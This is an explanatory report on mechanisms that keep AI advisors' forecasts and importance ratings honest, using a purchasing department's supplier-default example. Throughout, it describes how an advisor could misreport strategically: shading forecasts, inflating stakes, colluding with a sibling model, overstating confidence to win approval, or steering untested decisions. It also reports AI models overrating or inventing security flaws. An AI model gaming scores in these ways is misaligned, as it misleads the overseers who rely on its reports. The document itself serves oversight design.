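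This guarantee is weak for rare events. With one advisor, the baseline and 2,000 suppliers, the regret bound is about 75, while the baseline's total loss is only 95. The bound grows with the square root of the number of forecasts, so it eventually becomes useful. After 200,000 suppliers, it would be about 8% of the baseline's loss.

The rule did much better on real forecasts than its bound guarantees. Freeman and colleagues tested it on a public contest run by the website FiveThirtyEight, in which people gave probabilities for the 267 American football games of a season. More than 15,000 people entered in each of two seasons, and the researchers drew their groups of experts from the 302 and 375 who forecast every game. The Weighted-Score Update performed almost identically to multiplicative weights. Both did worse than Hedge, a close relative of multiplicative weights that is optimal for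 the Brier loss but gives no guarantee of honesty. The test compared the rules on the same fixed set of forecasts, so it measured how much accuracy the rule loses but not whether people would report more honestly under it.

An overseer that consults only one advisor at a time learns more slowly. Freeman and colleagues designed a version of the rule for this case, but its regret can grow as *T* to the power 2/3, where *T* is the number of forecasts. Mortazavi and colleagues proved that no choice of settings avoids this. With 100 times as many forecasts, the bound on average regret per forecast falls by a factor of less than 5, compared with 10 if regret grew as the square root of *T*. Zimmert and Marinov almost restored the square-root rate with a small correction to the losses. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) extends the theory to an overseer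 that picks several experts each time.

### Advisors that plan ahead

The Weighted-Score Update guarantees honesty only for advisors that look no further than the next update. Freeman and colleagues give an example with two advisors and two events. The first advisor believes the events have probabilities of 70% and 60%, while its rival reports 40% and 0%. If the step size is large enough, the first advisor's expected final weight is slightly higher when it reports 69.9% for the first event instead of 70%. The weight it can gain on any forecast is proportional to the product of the two advisors' weights, which is greatest when the weights are equal. It expects to gain on the second event, so it makes a slightly more cautious first forecast to keep its weight closer to one half. The gain from misreporting is negligible in this example, but nobody had proved that it always is.

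One answer is to accept reports that are nearly honest. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) studies a rule that weights each forecaster in proportion to the exponential of η times its total score. It proves that if η is below 0.25, any report more than 4η away from the forecaster's belief is a mistake, whatever the rivals do and however far ahead the forecaster plans. With η at 0.01, the advisor never gains by straying more than 4 percentage points from its belief. That error is small next to a 60% warning, but it is nearly as large as the department's baseline.

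An overseer needs lotteries to make exact honesty an expert's best strategy. Freeman and colleagues adapted I-ELF, the competition with a separate lottery for each question, into a rule called ELF-X. Before each new question, the overseer reruns the lotteries for all past questions and follows the expert that wins the most. A better score on any question improves an expert's chances in every later round, so even an expert that plans ahead should be honest. But Freeman and colleagues couldn't prove that ELF-X's regret per forecast would shrink to zero, and it did worse than the Weighted-Score Update on the football forecasts.

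*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) solves the problem with a rule called FPL-ELF. The overseer holds a lottery for each past question, drawing one expert at random and giving it a penalty, or "sad point", with probability ½ + ¼ × its loss. The overseer follows the expert with the fewest penalties on the next question, then redraws all the lotteries. Penalties make the choice of leader more stable than prizes would, because a leader can lose its place only when the overseer draws it.

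With *N* experts and *T* rounds, the regret of FPL-ELF grows no faster than √(*TN*) log *T*. If the experts were honest whatever the rule, an overseer could achieve regret of √(*T* log *N*). With 100 experts, the factor that depends on *N* is 10 for FPL-ELF and about 2 when honesty is guaranteed. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that any rule that makes exact honesty the best strategy must bring a similar increase in regret, but they haven't proved it.

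Like I-ELF, the rule keeps experts honest only if they believe the rounds are independent, in both the outcomes and their rivals' reports. Komiyama and colleagues call this condition belief independence. Suppose the advisor thinks that a default by the first supplier would signal a recession, in which a rival that always reports a 5% chance of default would do badly for the rest of the year. If the first supplier survives, the rival will be hard to beat whatever the advisor said. The advisor's first report therefore matters mainly if the supplier defaults, so it does best to report a higher chance of default than it believes.

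### When there is only one advisor

A department with a single advisor can let the baseline take the rival's place. The Weighted-Score Update then becomes

new weight = old weight × [1 − η × (1 − old weight) × (advisor's loss − baseline's loss)]

When the advisor's weight is 50% and η is 0.2, a 60% warning raises that weight by 3.7 points if the supplier defaults and lowers it by 1.8 points if the supplier survives. An advisor that repeats the 5% baseline keeps the same weight. The department must fix the baseline before it sees the report, without input from the advisor.

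The department could also let the advisor choose how much to stake on each supplier. In the older wagering mechanisms, a forecaster that expects to beat the average does best by staking as much as the rules allow, and otherwise by staking nothing, so the stake reveals little. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, change the payout to

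payout = stake × (gain over the baseline − *c* × stake)

where the overseer chooses the constant *c*. In their design the baseline comes from the other models' forecasts. The honesty result requires only that the advisor can't influence the baseline, so the department's 5% would serve. The best stake is the expected gain divided by 2*c*. If *c* is 0.5, an advisor that believes 60% should stake 0.30, one that believes 20% should stake 0.02, and one that agrees with the baseline should stake nothing. An advisor that believes 20% but wants to report 60% expects to do worse than the baseline, so its best stake is also zero. The advisor can thus ask for more influence when it has something to add, and asking falsely costs it money.

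Luo and colleagues tested the idea with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model learned from its payouts how much to stake, and the combined predictions were about as good as those of methods with access to every model's internal states. But an overconfident model stakes too much because it overestimates how much it will gain.

When an advisor is overconfident, scoring its reported probabilities and sending the vendor the calibration record is safer, since the vendor can then correct the probabilities itself. A useful advisor will still lose influence under this rule if the events it gives 60% happen only 25% of the time. But if the department scores corrected probabilities instead, the advisor can relabel every 60% as 90% with little lasting penalty, because the correction will adjust to the new labels.

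### Training the model on a proper score

An advisor's influence weight affects its reports only if the advisor, or someone who can change it, responds to the weight. A deployed model may not respond, because its parameters don't change when one customer gives it less influence. Developers can change the model directly by including a proper scoring rule in its training.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) did this for question answering in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Reinforcement learning usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing, as right-or-wrong tests do. They had the model also state its confidence, and subtracted the Brier loss of that confidence from the reward. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports *p*, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². The expected reward is therefore highest when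 the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its confidence honestly.

The log score is proper, but it would not work here. Subtracting the log loss instead of the Brier loss would give the model an expected reward of −0.19 for an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right. The model could get zero by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With natural logarithms, doing this gives a higher expected reward whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. The Brier loss avoids the problem because it is bounded.

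Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and they removed some of those paragraphs. The table also shows average results on six sets of questions that the model had not trained on. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, not squared.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
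|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier loss | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since merely asking the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to reason about its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

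On unfamiliar questions, the model trained with the new reward was still off by 21 percentage points on average, so it could easily report 26% for a supplier with a 5% risk. It also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. In a second experiment, on mathematics, a version that first imitated written examples of reasoning about uncertainty was the best calibrated, but it was less accurate on other subjects than the untrained model.

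The training questions also had answers that a computer could check immediately, whereas a forecast of default takes 90 days to resolve. A purchasing department can't train its own advisor this way, but it can ask the vendor which score the developer used and how well calibrated the model is on credit questions. Later training on users' ratings may make the model overconfident again.

### Collusion, and advisors with a stake in the decision

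All these rules assume that advisors act separately. Suppose two advisors with equal weights believe that a supplier's risk of default is 20% and 60%. If both report 40% instead, their combined Brier loss falls from 0.80 to 0.72 if the supplier defaults, and from 0.40 to 0.32 if it survives. In both cases, the Weighted-Score Update gives the pair more combined weight than honest reports would have, and gives the baseline less. The department also never learns that the advisors disagreed. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012) proves that such opportunities exist for any coalition that doesn't include everyone, and suggests that an intermediary such as a web portal could organise such a coalition. A vendor that sells two models under different names could coordinate their reports without negotiating with anyone.

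*Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021) points out that a lone advisor can still profit from copying its rivals' average, as in tournaments. The overseer can prevent this by comparing each advisor's score with the score of the others' average forecast, so that a copier gains nothing. Groups can still collude, so *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) proposes a payment rule called Scoring Rings. It arranges the advisors in a circle and pays each one its own score minus the score of the advisor behind it. When neighbours form a coalition, most of their scores cancel out, and no member expects to gain by joining.

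The rules also assume that the advisor doesn't care what the department does with the forecast. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) considers experts who do care, and who will misreport to get the decision they prefer unless the scoring rule accounts for that interest. Suppose the department pays the vendor $1,000 per unit of Brier gain and calls a meeting for any risk above 50%. An advisor that believes the risk is 20% loses about $90 in expected payment by reporting just over 50%, so it will exaggerate if the meeting is worth $500 to the vendor.

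Paying ten times as much per unit would raise that cost to $900 and prevent this exaggeration. But an advisor that believes 45% would still lose only about $25 by exaggerating enough to cross the threshold, so larger payments can't prevent exaggeration when the advisor's belief is already close to it. The department could instead pay the vendor $500 whenever no meeting is held, which would make the vendor indifferent to the decision. But the department would need to know that the meeting was worth $500 to the vendor, and the vendor would have an incentive to overstate that value.

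## Keeping claims of importance honest

An advisor whose probabilities are honest can still get the department to act by exaggerating what a default would cost.

A back-up order is worth placing when

probability of default > cost of acting / loss avoided

If an order costs $10,000 and would avoid a loss of $200,000, the threshold for issuing it is a 5% risk of that loss. If the advisor exaggerates the loss to $1,000,000, the threshold falls to 1%, and a reported risk of 2% leads to an order that costs $10,000 but prevents an average loss of $4,000. Exaggerating the loss fivefold has the same effect on the decision as exaggerating the probability fivefold, but the Brier score penalises only the exaggerated probability.

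People inflate importance too. *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes users of reporting platforms who declare an emergency, use urgent words or make up details to get priority.

### When the advisor weights its own forecasts

If the department lets the advisor rate each forecast's importance from 1 to 5 and multiplies the forecast's score by that rating, every supplier will get the same rating, so the ratings will carry no information. Suppose the score is the advisor's Brier gain over the 5% baseline. An honest advisor expects a gain of 0.0225 when it believes the risk is 20% and 0.3025 when it believes the risk is 60%. Because both gains are positive, it does best by choosing 5 every time, whether the supplier makes a vital part or paper clips. If the score is the Brier loss instead, the advisor expects some loss on every forecast short of certainty, so it always chooses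 1.

If the charge rose with the square of the stake, as in Luo and colleagues' wagering rule, the advisor's choices would vary again. But those choices would then reflect how much the advisor disagrees with the baseline, which is unrelated to the cost of a default.

The department can safely choose the weights itself. If it decides before the report arrives that a forecast about a vital part will count five times as much, every possible report has five times the expected loss, so the advisor still minimizes its expected loss by reporting what it believes.

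### When the weight depends on the outcome

The weight must also be the same whether or not the supplier defaults. A department may want to break this condition, because missing a default usually costs more than a false alarm. Suppose the Brier loss counts *k* times if the supplier defaults and once if it survives. An advisor that believes *q* and reports *p* expects a loss of

*kq*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

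which is lowest when

*p* = *kq*/(*kq* + 1 − *q*)

If the advisor's belief is 5% and *k* is 5, its best report is 21%. In general, the best report multiplies the advisor's odds by *k*. This also holds under the log score. The department could divide the reported odds by *k* to recover the belief, but it would then read an honest 5% as 1%. Leaving the score alone is simpler, because the threshold for placing an order already accounts for the cost of a missed default.

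### The forecaster's dilemma

An organisation that examines forecasts only after a disaster in effect makes *k* infinite, so every supplier does best by reporting 100%. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how this happens in public life. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court later acquitted the scientists, but a forecaster who followed the trial could have concluded that warning too often was safer.

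Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes to show how such reviews mislead. An informed forecaster knew the average around which each outcome would vary. An "extremist" knew the same average but always added 2.5 to it.

| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, outcomes in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| No information, always forecasts the overall average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
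| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but looks best if the reviewer considers only extreme outcomes. Most of those outcomes were extreme partly because chance pushed them above their expected value, so a forecast that is always too high comes closer to them.

Lerch and colleagues point out that grouping cases by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids the problem. The department can therefore review all warnings above 50%, provided it includes the suppliers that survived. It can also review every forecast about a vital part.

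When an AI advisor forecasts a quantity, such as a loss in dollars, an overseer can emphasise extreme values without distorting the forecasts by judging every case with specially weighted scores that remain proper. Lerch and colleagues doubted that these scores improve on ordinary ones, but *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) found them useful when the overseer cares about only part of the range. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) offers a similar solution for single-number forecasts.

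### Events that can come true early

A proper score can also stop encouraging honest forecasts because of when it arrives. The department can score a default as soon as it happens, but it can't score a survival until day 90. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) proves that forecasters who care more about early results than late ones will then overstate the chance of the event.

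Suppose the advisor values an early score 1 + *r* times as much as a late one, and *e* is the probability it gives to an early default. Under the Brier score, its best report is

(*q* + *er*)/(1 + *er*)

Suppose the vendor's contract comes up for renewal on day 30, so the vendor values results before then twice as much as later ones (*r* = 1). If the advisor estimates a 20% risk of default, with half of that risk in the first 30 days, its best report is 27%. If asked for the chance of survival, it would report 73% instead of 80%. Interest rates alone would hardly matter over 90 days, since the best report is still below 20.2% when *r* is 2%.

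Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect among 202 active forecasters on Metaculus, which awards points soon after a question resolves. They compared questions that resolve on a fixed date, such as who will win an election, with questions that resolve early if the event happens, such as whether a president will dissolve parliament before the end of a term.

| | Fixed date | Can come true early |
|---|---|---|
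| Number of questions | 775 | 798 |
| How often events given a 25% chance happened | 23.2% | 17.1% |
| Average forecast for events that happen 30% of the time | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| Average forecast for events that happen 70% of the time | 70% | 79% |
| Brier loss due to poor calibration | 0.0023 | 0.011 |

The difference remained when Hoga and Lehmann compared each forecaster's answers on the two kinds of question and adjusted for topic, but it was small for unlikely events. For events that happen 10% of the time, their fitted lines imply average forecasts of about 14% on fixed-date questions and 15% on the others. The effect should therefore matter more for the advisor's bold warnings than for its routine forecasts.

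Impatience may not be the cause. Hoga and Lehmann argue against a simple bias because forecasts were too low on a limited set of questions about whether something would *not* happen. But people who expect too much change would overestimate the chance that something will happen and underestimate the chance that it won't, even if they didn't care when their points arrived. An AI advisor might have learned the same bias from human forecasts, or it might have neither that bias nor impatience.

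Hoga and Lehmann prefer to score all of a quarter's forecasts on the same day, whatever happened earlier. This would help in either case if the department can wait. The department would learn more slowly from early defaults, though, and buyers will probably still praise the advisor on the day its warning comes true. Paying more for later results would also work in theory, but the department would need to know how impatient the vendor is.

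### How severe are the flaws that AI finds?

Software security has some of the best data on how AI systems judge importance, because people who report a flaw usually rate its severity and others check the rating. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a search of more than 1,000 open-source projects with an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, examined 1,752 of the reported flaws the model had rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. The model had overrated the severity of 493 real flaws, about three times the 165 reports that turned out not to be real flaws.

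Some of the 493 would appear even if the model's ratings were right on average. The reviewers in this sample looked only at flaws that the model had given its top two ratings, so they could find overstatements but hardly any understatements.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a wider gap in Anthropic's public ledger. Among flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. If the maintainers were right, then even if Claude gave that label to every serious flaw, it also gave it to 83% of the others, so the label has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.2. Maintainers may have reasons to play down flaws in their own software, and Garrity's employer sells a competing source of severity information. Garrity suspects that the model was rating severity with a generic prompt.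 If so, the overstatement was an error of judgment and not importance inflation, but it wastes just as much of a reader's time.

Assessing a reported vulnerability can take considerable time. Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, according to Stenberg (2026) in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. After several hours' work, Stenberg's security team concluded that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity vulnerability. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says assessing a report takes hours to days, and that AI is great at finding bugs but "still weak at understanding security context."

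Other reports described flaws that didn't exist. In Little CMS's *Vibe Security Researchers* (2026), the maintainer of that open-source software describes "high importance vulnerability" reports about one such flaw. The senders gave no steps for reproducing it and mostly ignored the maintainer's replies. According to Constantin's *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (2026), the security firm JFrog found that AI had invented 54 of 55 vulnerabilities from a single online code repository. The invented vulnerabilities still reached the US government's official database, and one received the maximum severity score of 10.

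When most alarms are false or trivial, people stop responding to them. *Project Hermes* (2026) cites older research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction warnings and similar alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that only about 0.01% of daily alerts in one large computer-security operation were linked to a real attack. A purchasing department that gets an "urgent" warning about every supplier will soon stop reading them carefully.

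### Fixing the stakes before the forecast

The most direct remedy is for the department to estimate the losses itself. At the start of each quarter, a buyer can write down the cost of a default by each supplier and the cost of a back-up order. The advisor then reports only a probability, so its opinion of the stakes can't affect the threshold.

The curl project does something similar, although it rates each flaw after the report arrives. The maintainers assign one of four severity levels, whatever the reporter claimed. Stenberg explains that they will reconsider if someone gives a convincing argument against the rating. The department needs a similar appeal process, because the advisor may have information about the stakes that the buyer lacks. For example, it may have found that two apparently independent suppliers depend on the same factory. The advisor should submit that evidence to the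 buyer, who should check it and decide whether to change the figure.

This remedy takes staff time, and the estimates go out of date. A department with thousands of suppliers may have to estimate losses only for the largest contracts and let the advisor help sort the rest.

### A quota of urgent labels

If the advisor does label suppliers as urgent, the department can limit how many it may label. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) shows why this can produce honest reports without payments. In one of its examples, two people vote on a proposal, and each cares about the result either strongly or weakly. On a single vote, both would always claim to care strongly. If they vote on many proposals and may make that claim on only half of them, they have to choose which proposals matter more to them, and they do best to make the claim where it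 is true.

Suppose the department buys from 100 suppliers and expects about 10 of them to be vital, meaning that a default by any one of them would stop production. It gives the advisor exactly 10 urgent labels. If the advisor moves a label from a vital supplier to a trivial one, it gains a meeting about the trivial supplier but loses the one about the vital supplier, so it has no reason to mislabel suppliers as long as it prefers the meeting about the vital one. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the share of wrong decisions shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows, provided that the cases are independent and the overseer knows how common each kind is.

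With a limited number of suppliers, some labels will be wrong even if the advisor is as honest as the quota allows. If the quota is ten labels and 12 suppliers are vital, two get no label. If only 8 are vital, two labels go to suppliers that aren't. When each supplier independently has a 10% chance of being vital, the average number of errors is about 2.4. *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) gives a general limit on such errors. In its example, a doctor has a quota for prescribing a drug. With 100 patients and a quota that matches how common the need is, the expected number of wrong prescriptions is at most five.

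They also calculate how much harm a wrong quota causes. If the doctor has many patients and the quota is 1 percentage point too low, fewer than 2% of them get the wrong treatment. No other way of linking the decisions offers a better guarantee, but none can produce the right decisions without a good estimate of how common the need is.

### Emergencies that exceed the quota

Ball and Kattwinkel ask what happens if every student in a class deserves an A. If a fire at a shared warehouse made 30 parts irreplaceable overnight, the advisor would have only 10 labels for 30 vital suppliers.

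A recession would not cause this problem, because the label describes how much the department would lose in a default, and a recession mainly makes defaults more likely. The advisor can report any number of high probabilities. A quota on the warnings themselves would be much more dangerous, because defaults tend to cluster.

When an emergency raises the stakes for many suppliers at once, the department can let the advisor exceed its quota of labels. A buyer might immediately check each extra label, and each unjustified one might reduce the advisor's next quarterly quota by two, so an advisor that used labels only to get attention would run out of them. After the warehouse fire, the first few checks would confirm the emergency, and the department could lift the quota.

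Removing the quota doesn't guarantee that readers will notice emergencies either, since they learn to ignore a label that appears on nine reports out of ten. They can still notice a real emergency if they look at the evidence and pay little attention to the label. In October 2026 the curl project brought a release forward by a few weeks because of a single report of a serious flaw (Stenberg, 2026). The same release also fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities.

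### Ranking suppliers instead of rating them

Asking for a ranking constrains the advisor more than a quota does, because the advisor can move one supplier up only by moving another down. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative cheap talk*, show that a ranking can be credible even when the expert exaggerates so much that nobody would believe a rating. For example, a professor who praises every student can still give an employer useful information by ranking the students.

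Suppose losses from a default are spread evenly between zero and $400,000. If the advisor honestly ranks three suppliers by loss, the department should expect losses of $100,000, $200,000 and $300,000. These estimates are rough, with a standard deviation of about $89,000 for the middle supplier. With 99 suppliers, the standard deviation for the middle one falls to about $20,000. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that with enough independent cases, a full ranking conveys practically everything the expert knows.

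The department should insist on a full ranking, because an advisor may prefer to group suppliers. The slides for *Comparative Cheap Talk* include an example that fits the department well. Suppose the department calls a meeting about any supplier whose expected loss is above $240,000. If the advisor ranks all three suppliers, the department calls one meeting, about the supplier with an expected loss of $300,000. If the advisor says only that two suppliers are worse than the third, each of the two has an expected loss of $250,000, and the department calls two meetings.

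A ranking is less credible when the advisor has a favourite. If the vendor earns a commission when the department drops one particular supplier, the advisor has a reason to put that supplier first whatever the facts. Large known differences between suppliers also make a ranking less credible. The department will worry about an obviously vital supplier wherever it ranks, so the advisor may prefer to use the top place to draw attention to another. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that with enough suppliers some will be similar enough for an honest comparison, so the department can ask for separate rankings within groups of similar contracts. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010) extend the idea in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, finding that even an expert who wants the same result whatever the truth is can make credible comparisons.

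*Credible Ratings* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2008) shows a related result, that a rating agency's good ratings are more credible on average when it rates all its clients together than when it rates each one separately.

A ranking also doesn't show how large the losses would be. Some supplier always comes first, even in a quarter when no default would do much harm, so the department still needs to estimate at least a few of the losses itself to convert the ranking into dollars.

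### Auditing the stated losses

Whichever method the department uses, it should record any loss the advisor states and later compare it with the actual loss. Squared error is a suitable score, because an advisor minimises its expected score by stating the average loss it expects from a default. The department can score the estimate only after a default. This doesn't recreate the forecaster's dilemma, because the advisor was estimating the loss in the event of a default, but auditing only the expensive defaults would.

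With 100 suppliers, only about five will default each quarter, and back-up orders may have reduced some of the losses. The department can get more evidence by choosing suppliers at random and asking a buyer to estimate the loss from a default by each one, without seeing the advisor's figure. The sample should include suppliers that the advisor called unimportant. Otherwise, as with Claude's top-rated flaws, an advisor that is right on average will appear to exaggerate.

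Anthropic (2026) publishes a ledger that shows how such an audit can work. Before telling a maintainer about a flaw, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the details, as agents in Foresight Arena do with their forecasts. After Anthropic sends the report, the ledger lists the severity ratings from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer separately, where they exist. But audits take time. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities and knew of patches for 629.

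The department needs to audit only a small share of the stated losses if the penalty for inflating them is large enough. If an inflated loss earns the vendor a meeting worth $500 and the department checks one claim in ten, the penalty must exceed $5,000 to remove the gain. An honest advisor will sometimes overestimate a loss, so the department should base the penalty on the average overstatement across many suppliers. The advisor could then inflate one loss without penalty only by understating others, much as under a quota.

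## When advice changes the outcome or hides it

Scores and audits compare a forecast with an outcome, but the department's response to a warning can change the outcome. A back-up order protects the department without affecting whether the supplier defaults, so the forecast can still be checked fairly. But paying the supplier's invoices early may prevent a default, and dropping the supplier may cause one.

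### Forecasts for each action

Suppose a supplier has a 60% risk of default if the department pays on its usual terms and a 10% risk if it pays early. The department pays early whenever the advisor reports a risk above 50%. Such a report lowers the risk to 10%, and any other report leaves it at 60%, so no report can be accurate. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes the same problem for a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads governments to impose social distancing.

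The department can avoid this problem by asking for a separate forecast for each action it might take. The advisor might report a 60% risk on the usual terms and a 10% risk with early payment, and both figures can be right whatever the department does. This works if the report affects the supplier only through the department's action. If the supplier's bank hears of the warning and calls in a loan, even a conditional forecast can change the risk it describes.

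### The forecast that nobody tests

With conditional forecasts, the department sees only the outcome of the action it takes. This gives the advisor a reason to steer the decision.

Suppose a default would cost $200,000 and early payment costs $40,000, so paying early is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of default by more than 20 percentage points. The advisor estimates that early payment would cut one supplier's risk from 20% to 5%, which isn't enough. If the advisor reports this, the department keeps to its usual terms and the advisor's expected Brier loss is 0.16. If it reports 60% and 5% instead, the department pays early and never finds out that the 60% was false. The advisor's expected loss falls to 0.0475 because the outcome is now easier to predict.

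Othman and Sandholm (2010) discovered this problem and proved that if the overseer always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule can make honesty about every action strictly better for the advisor than any other policy.

Scoring an advisor on how much it improves an existing forecast can still reward lying. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks likelier to make a profit. The current forecasts are 67% for solar and 40% for wind. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 33% chance. If the expert reports both beliefs honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast needed no correction. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance, while still giving solar 33%, the company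 chooses solar, and the expert profits from correcting the solar forecast.

AI agents may have the same incentive when they ask for permission to act. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) analyses an agent that gets approval by stating high confidence. Even though the overseer scores every task, the agent's reward for approval still conflicts with its reward for accuracy.

### A 10% holdout

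Chen and colleagues' remedy is to give every action some chance of being chosen and to divide the score by the chance of the action taken. The department could read the forecasts, then choose at random, with a 90% chance of taking the better-looking action and a 10% chance of taking the other. The table shows the advisor's expected loss for the supplier whose risk is 20% on the usual terms and 5% with early payment.

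| | Honest report (20% and 5%) | Exaggerated report (60% and 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| No holdout | 0.160 | 0.048 |
| 10% holdout, ordinary Brier loss | 0.149 | 0.075 |
| 10% holdout, loss divided by the action's probability | 0.208 | 0.368 |

Random choice alone is not enough, because the department would still test the exaggerated figure only one time in ten. Dividing the score by the probability of the test makes that test count ten times as much. The advisor's expected total is then the same as if the department could observe both actions, so the false 60% lowers its expected score by 0.16, the square of the 40-point exaggeration. Chen and colleagues compare the overseer to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If any question might be graded, and the less likely ones carry more weight, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

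A holdout sometimes requires the department to knowingly do the wrong thing. Suppose the advisor correctly reports that early payment would cut the risk from 60% to 15% for each of 130 suppliers. Early payment then saves an average of $50,000 per supplier, after its cost. Withholding it from the 13 suppliers in the holdout costs the department about $650,000. Those 13 outcomes are only enough to estimate the 60% risk with a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

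A smaller holdout costs less, and Chen and colleagues prove that any probability above zero still gives the advisor an incentive to report honestly. But with a 1% holdout, each held-out outcome would count a hundred times, so a single one could dominate a quarter's score. The department can instead vary the probability by supplier, using a large holdout for small contracts and a tiny one for large contracts, as long as it divides each score by that supplier's probability.

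### When a holdout is unacceptable

A department shouldn't withhold help at random when the harm would be irreversible or would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. If the supplier makes valves for hospital ventilators, learning about the advisor doesn't justify risking a shortage. A holdout is also wrong when one default could ruin the company. In such cases it wouldn't work anyway, because Chen and colleagues' result requires the advisor to believe that the department would really withhold help, and the advisor wouldn't believe it.

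The department can still randomise between acceptable actions, such as paying a supplier early and sending an accountant. But this doesn't test the advisor's forecast of what would happen without help, so the survival of a supplier that got help is no reason to trust that forecast more.

Another option is to pay for a recommendation instead of forecasts. Chen and colleagues suggest giving a single expert a share of the profit, so that the expert wants what the decision maker wants. The purchasing department could deduct 1% of its costs from the vendor's fee. Early payment would cut the supplier's risk from 20% to 5%, but the expected cost is $50,000 with early payment and $40,000 on the usual terms, so the vendor can expect a higher fee if it recommends the usual terms. The department should base the deduction on its actual costs, not on the "savings" from the advice, because calculating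 savings would again depend on the untested forecast.

Boeken and colleagues also show how to get an honest probability. The overseer adds to the advisor's reward a proper score on the forecast for the recommended action, small enough that it can never outweigh the difference between the best action and the next best. Forecasts for the rejected actions still affect the reward only through the recommendation.

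### Warnings that make themselves true

A warning can also cause the event it predicts. Suppose other customers and the supplier's bank see the advisor's reports and react, so that a report of *p* makes the true probability of default 0.2 + 0.7*p*. The only report that matches the resulting risk is about 67%, the solution to *p* = 0.2 + 0.7*p*.

| Report | Probability of default that results | Expected Brier loss |
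|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 67% | 67% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The honest report has the worst score of the three. Normally the advisor cannot affect the part of its expected Brier loss that comes from the event's uncertainty. Here a report of 100% makes the default nearly certain, and this drop in uncertainty reduces the expected loss by more than the 10-point error adds.

Comparing the advisor with the 5% baseline strengthens the temptation to exaggerate, because a default that the advisor helped cause also worsens the baseline's score. The expected gain over the baseline is 0.38 for the honest report and 0.71 for a report of 100%.

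Influence this strong is unusual, but weak influence also distorts reports. Suppose a report of *p* makes the risk 0.18 + 0.1*p*, so the self-consistent report is 20%. Under the plain Brier score, the advisor's best report is about 16%, because the score pushes reports away from 50%, where uncertainty is greatest. If the department instead scores the gain over the 5% baseline, the best report is about 22%, because the score now pushes reports away from 5%. A score that is proper for ordinary forecasts can therefore reward strategically bold reports when forecasts affect outcomes.

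Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule: in some cases, the best-scoring report is not the self-consistent one. Under mild assumptions about how reports affect events, the two almost never match unless the best-scoring report expresses certainty. With the Brier score and two outcomes, the distortion is at most the strength of the influence (0.1 in the last example) times the report's distance from 50%. An advisor with that much influence would therefore misstate a risk by at most 5 percentage points.

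They also simulated 948 random cases, each with five possible outcomes. The average error was about as large as moving 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. Because the simulations assumed a simple linear influence, they show that sizeable errors are possible but not how large errors are in practice.

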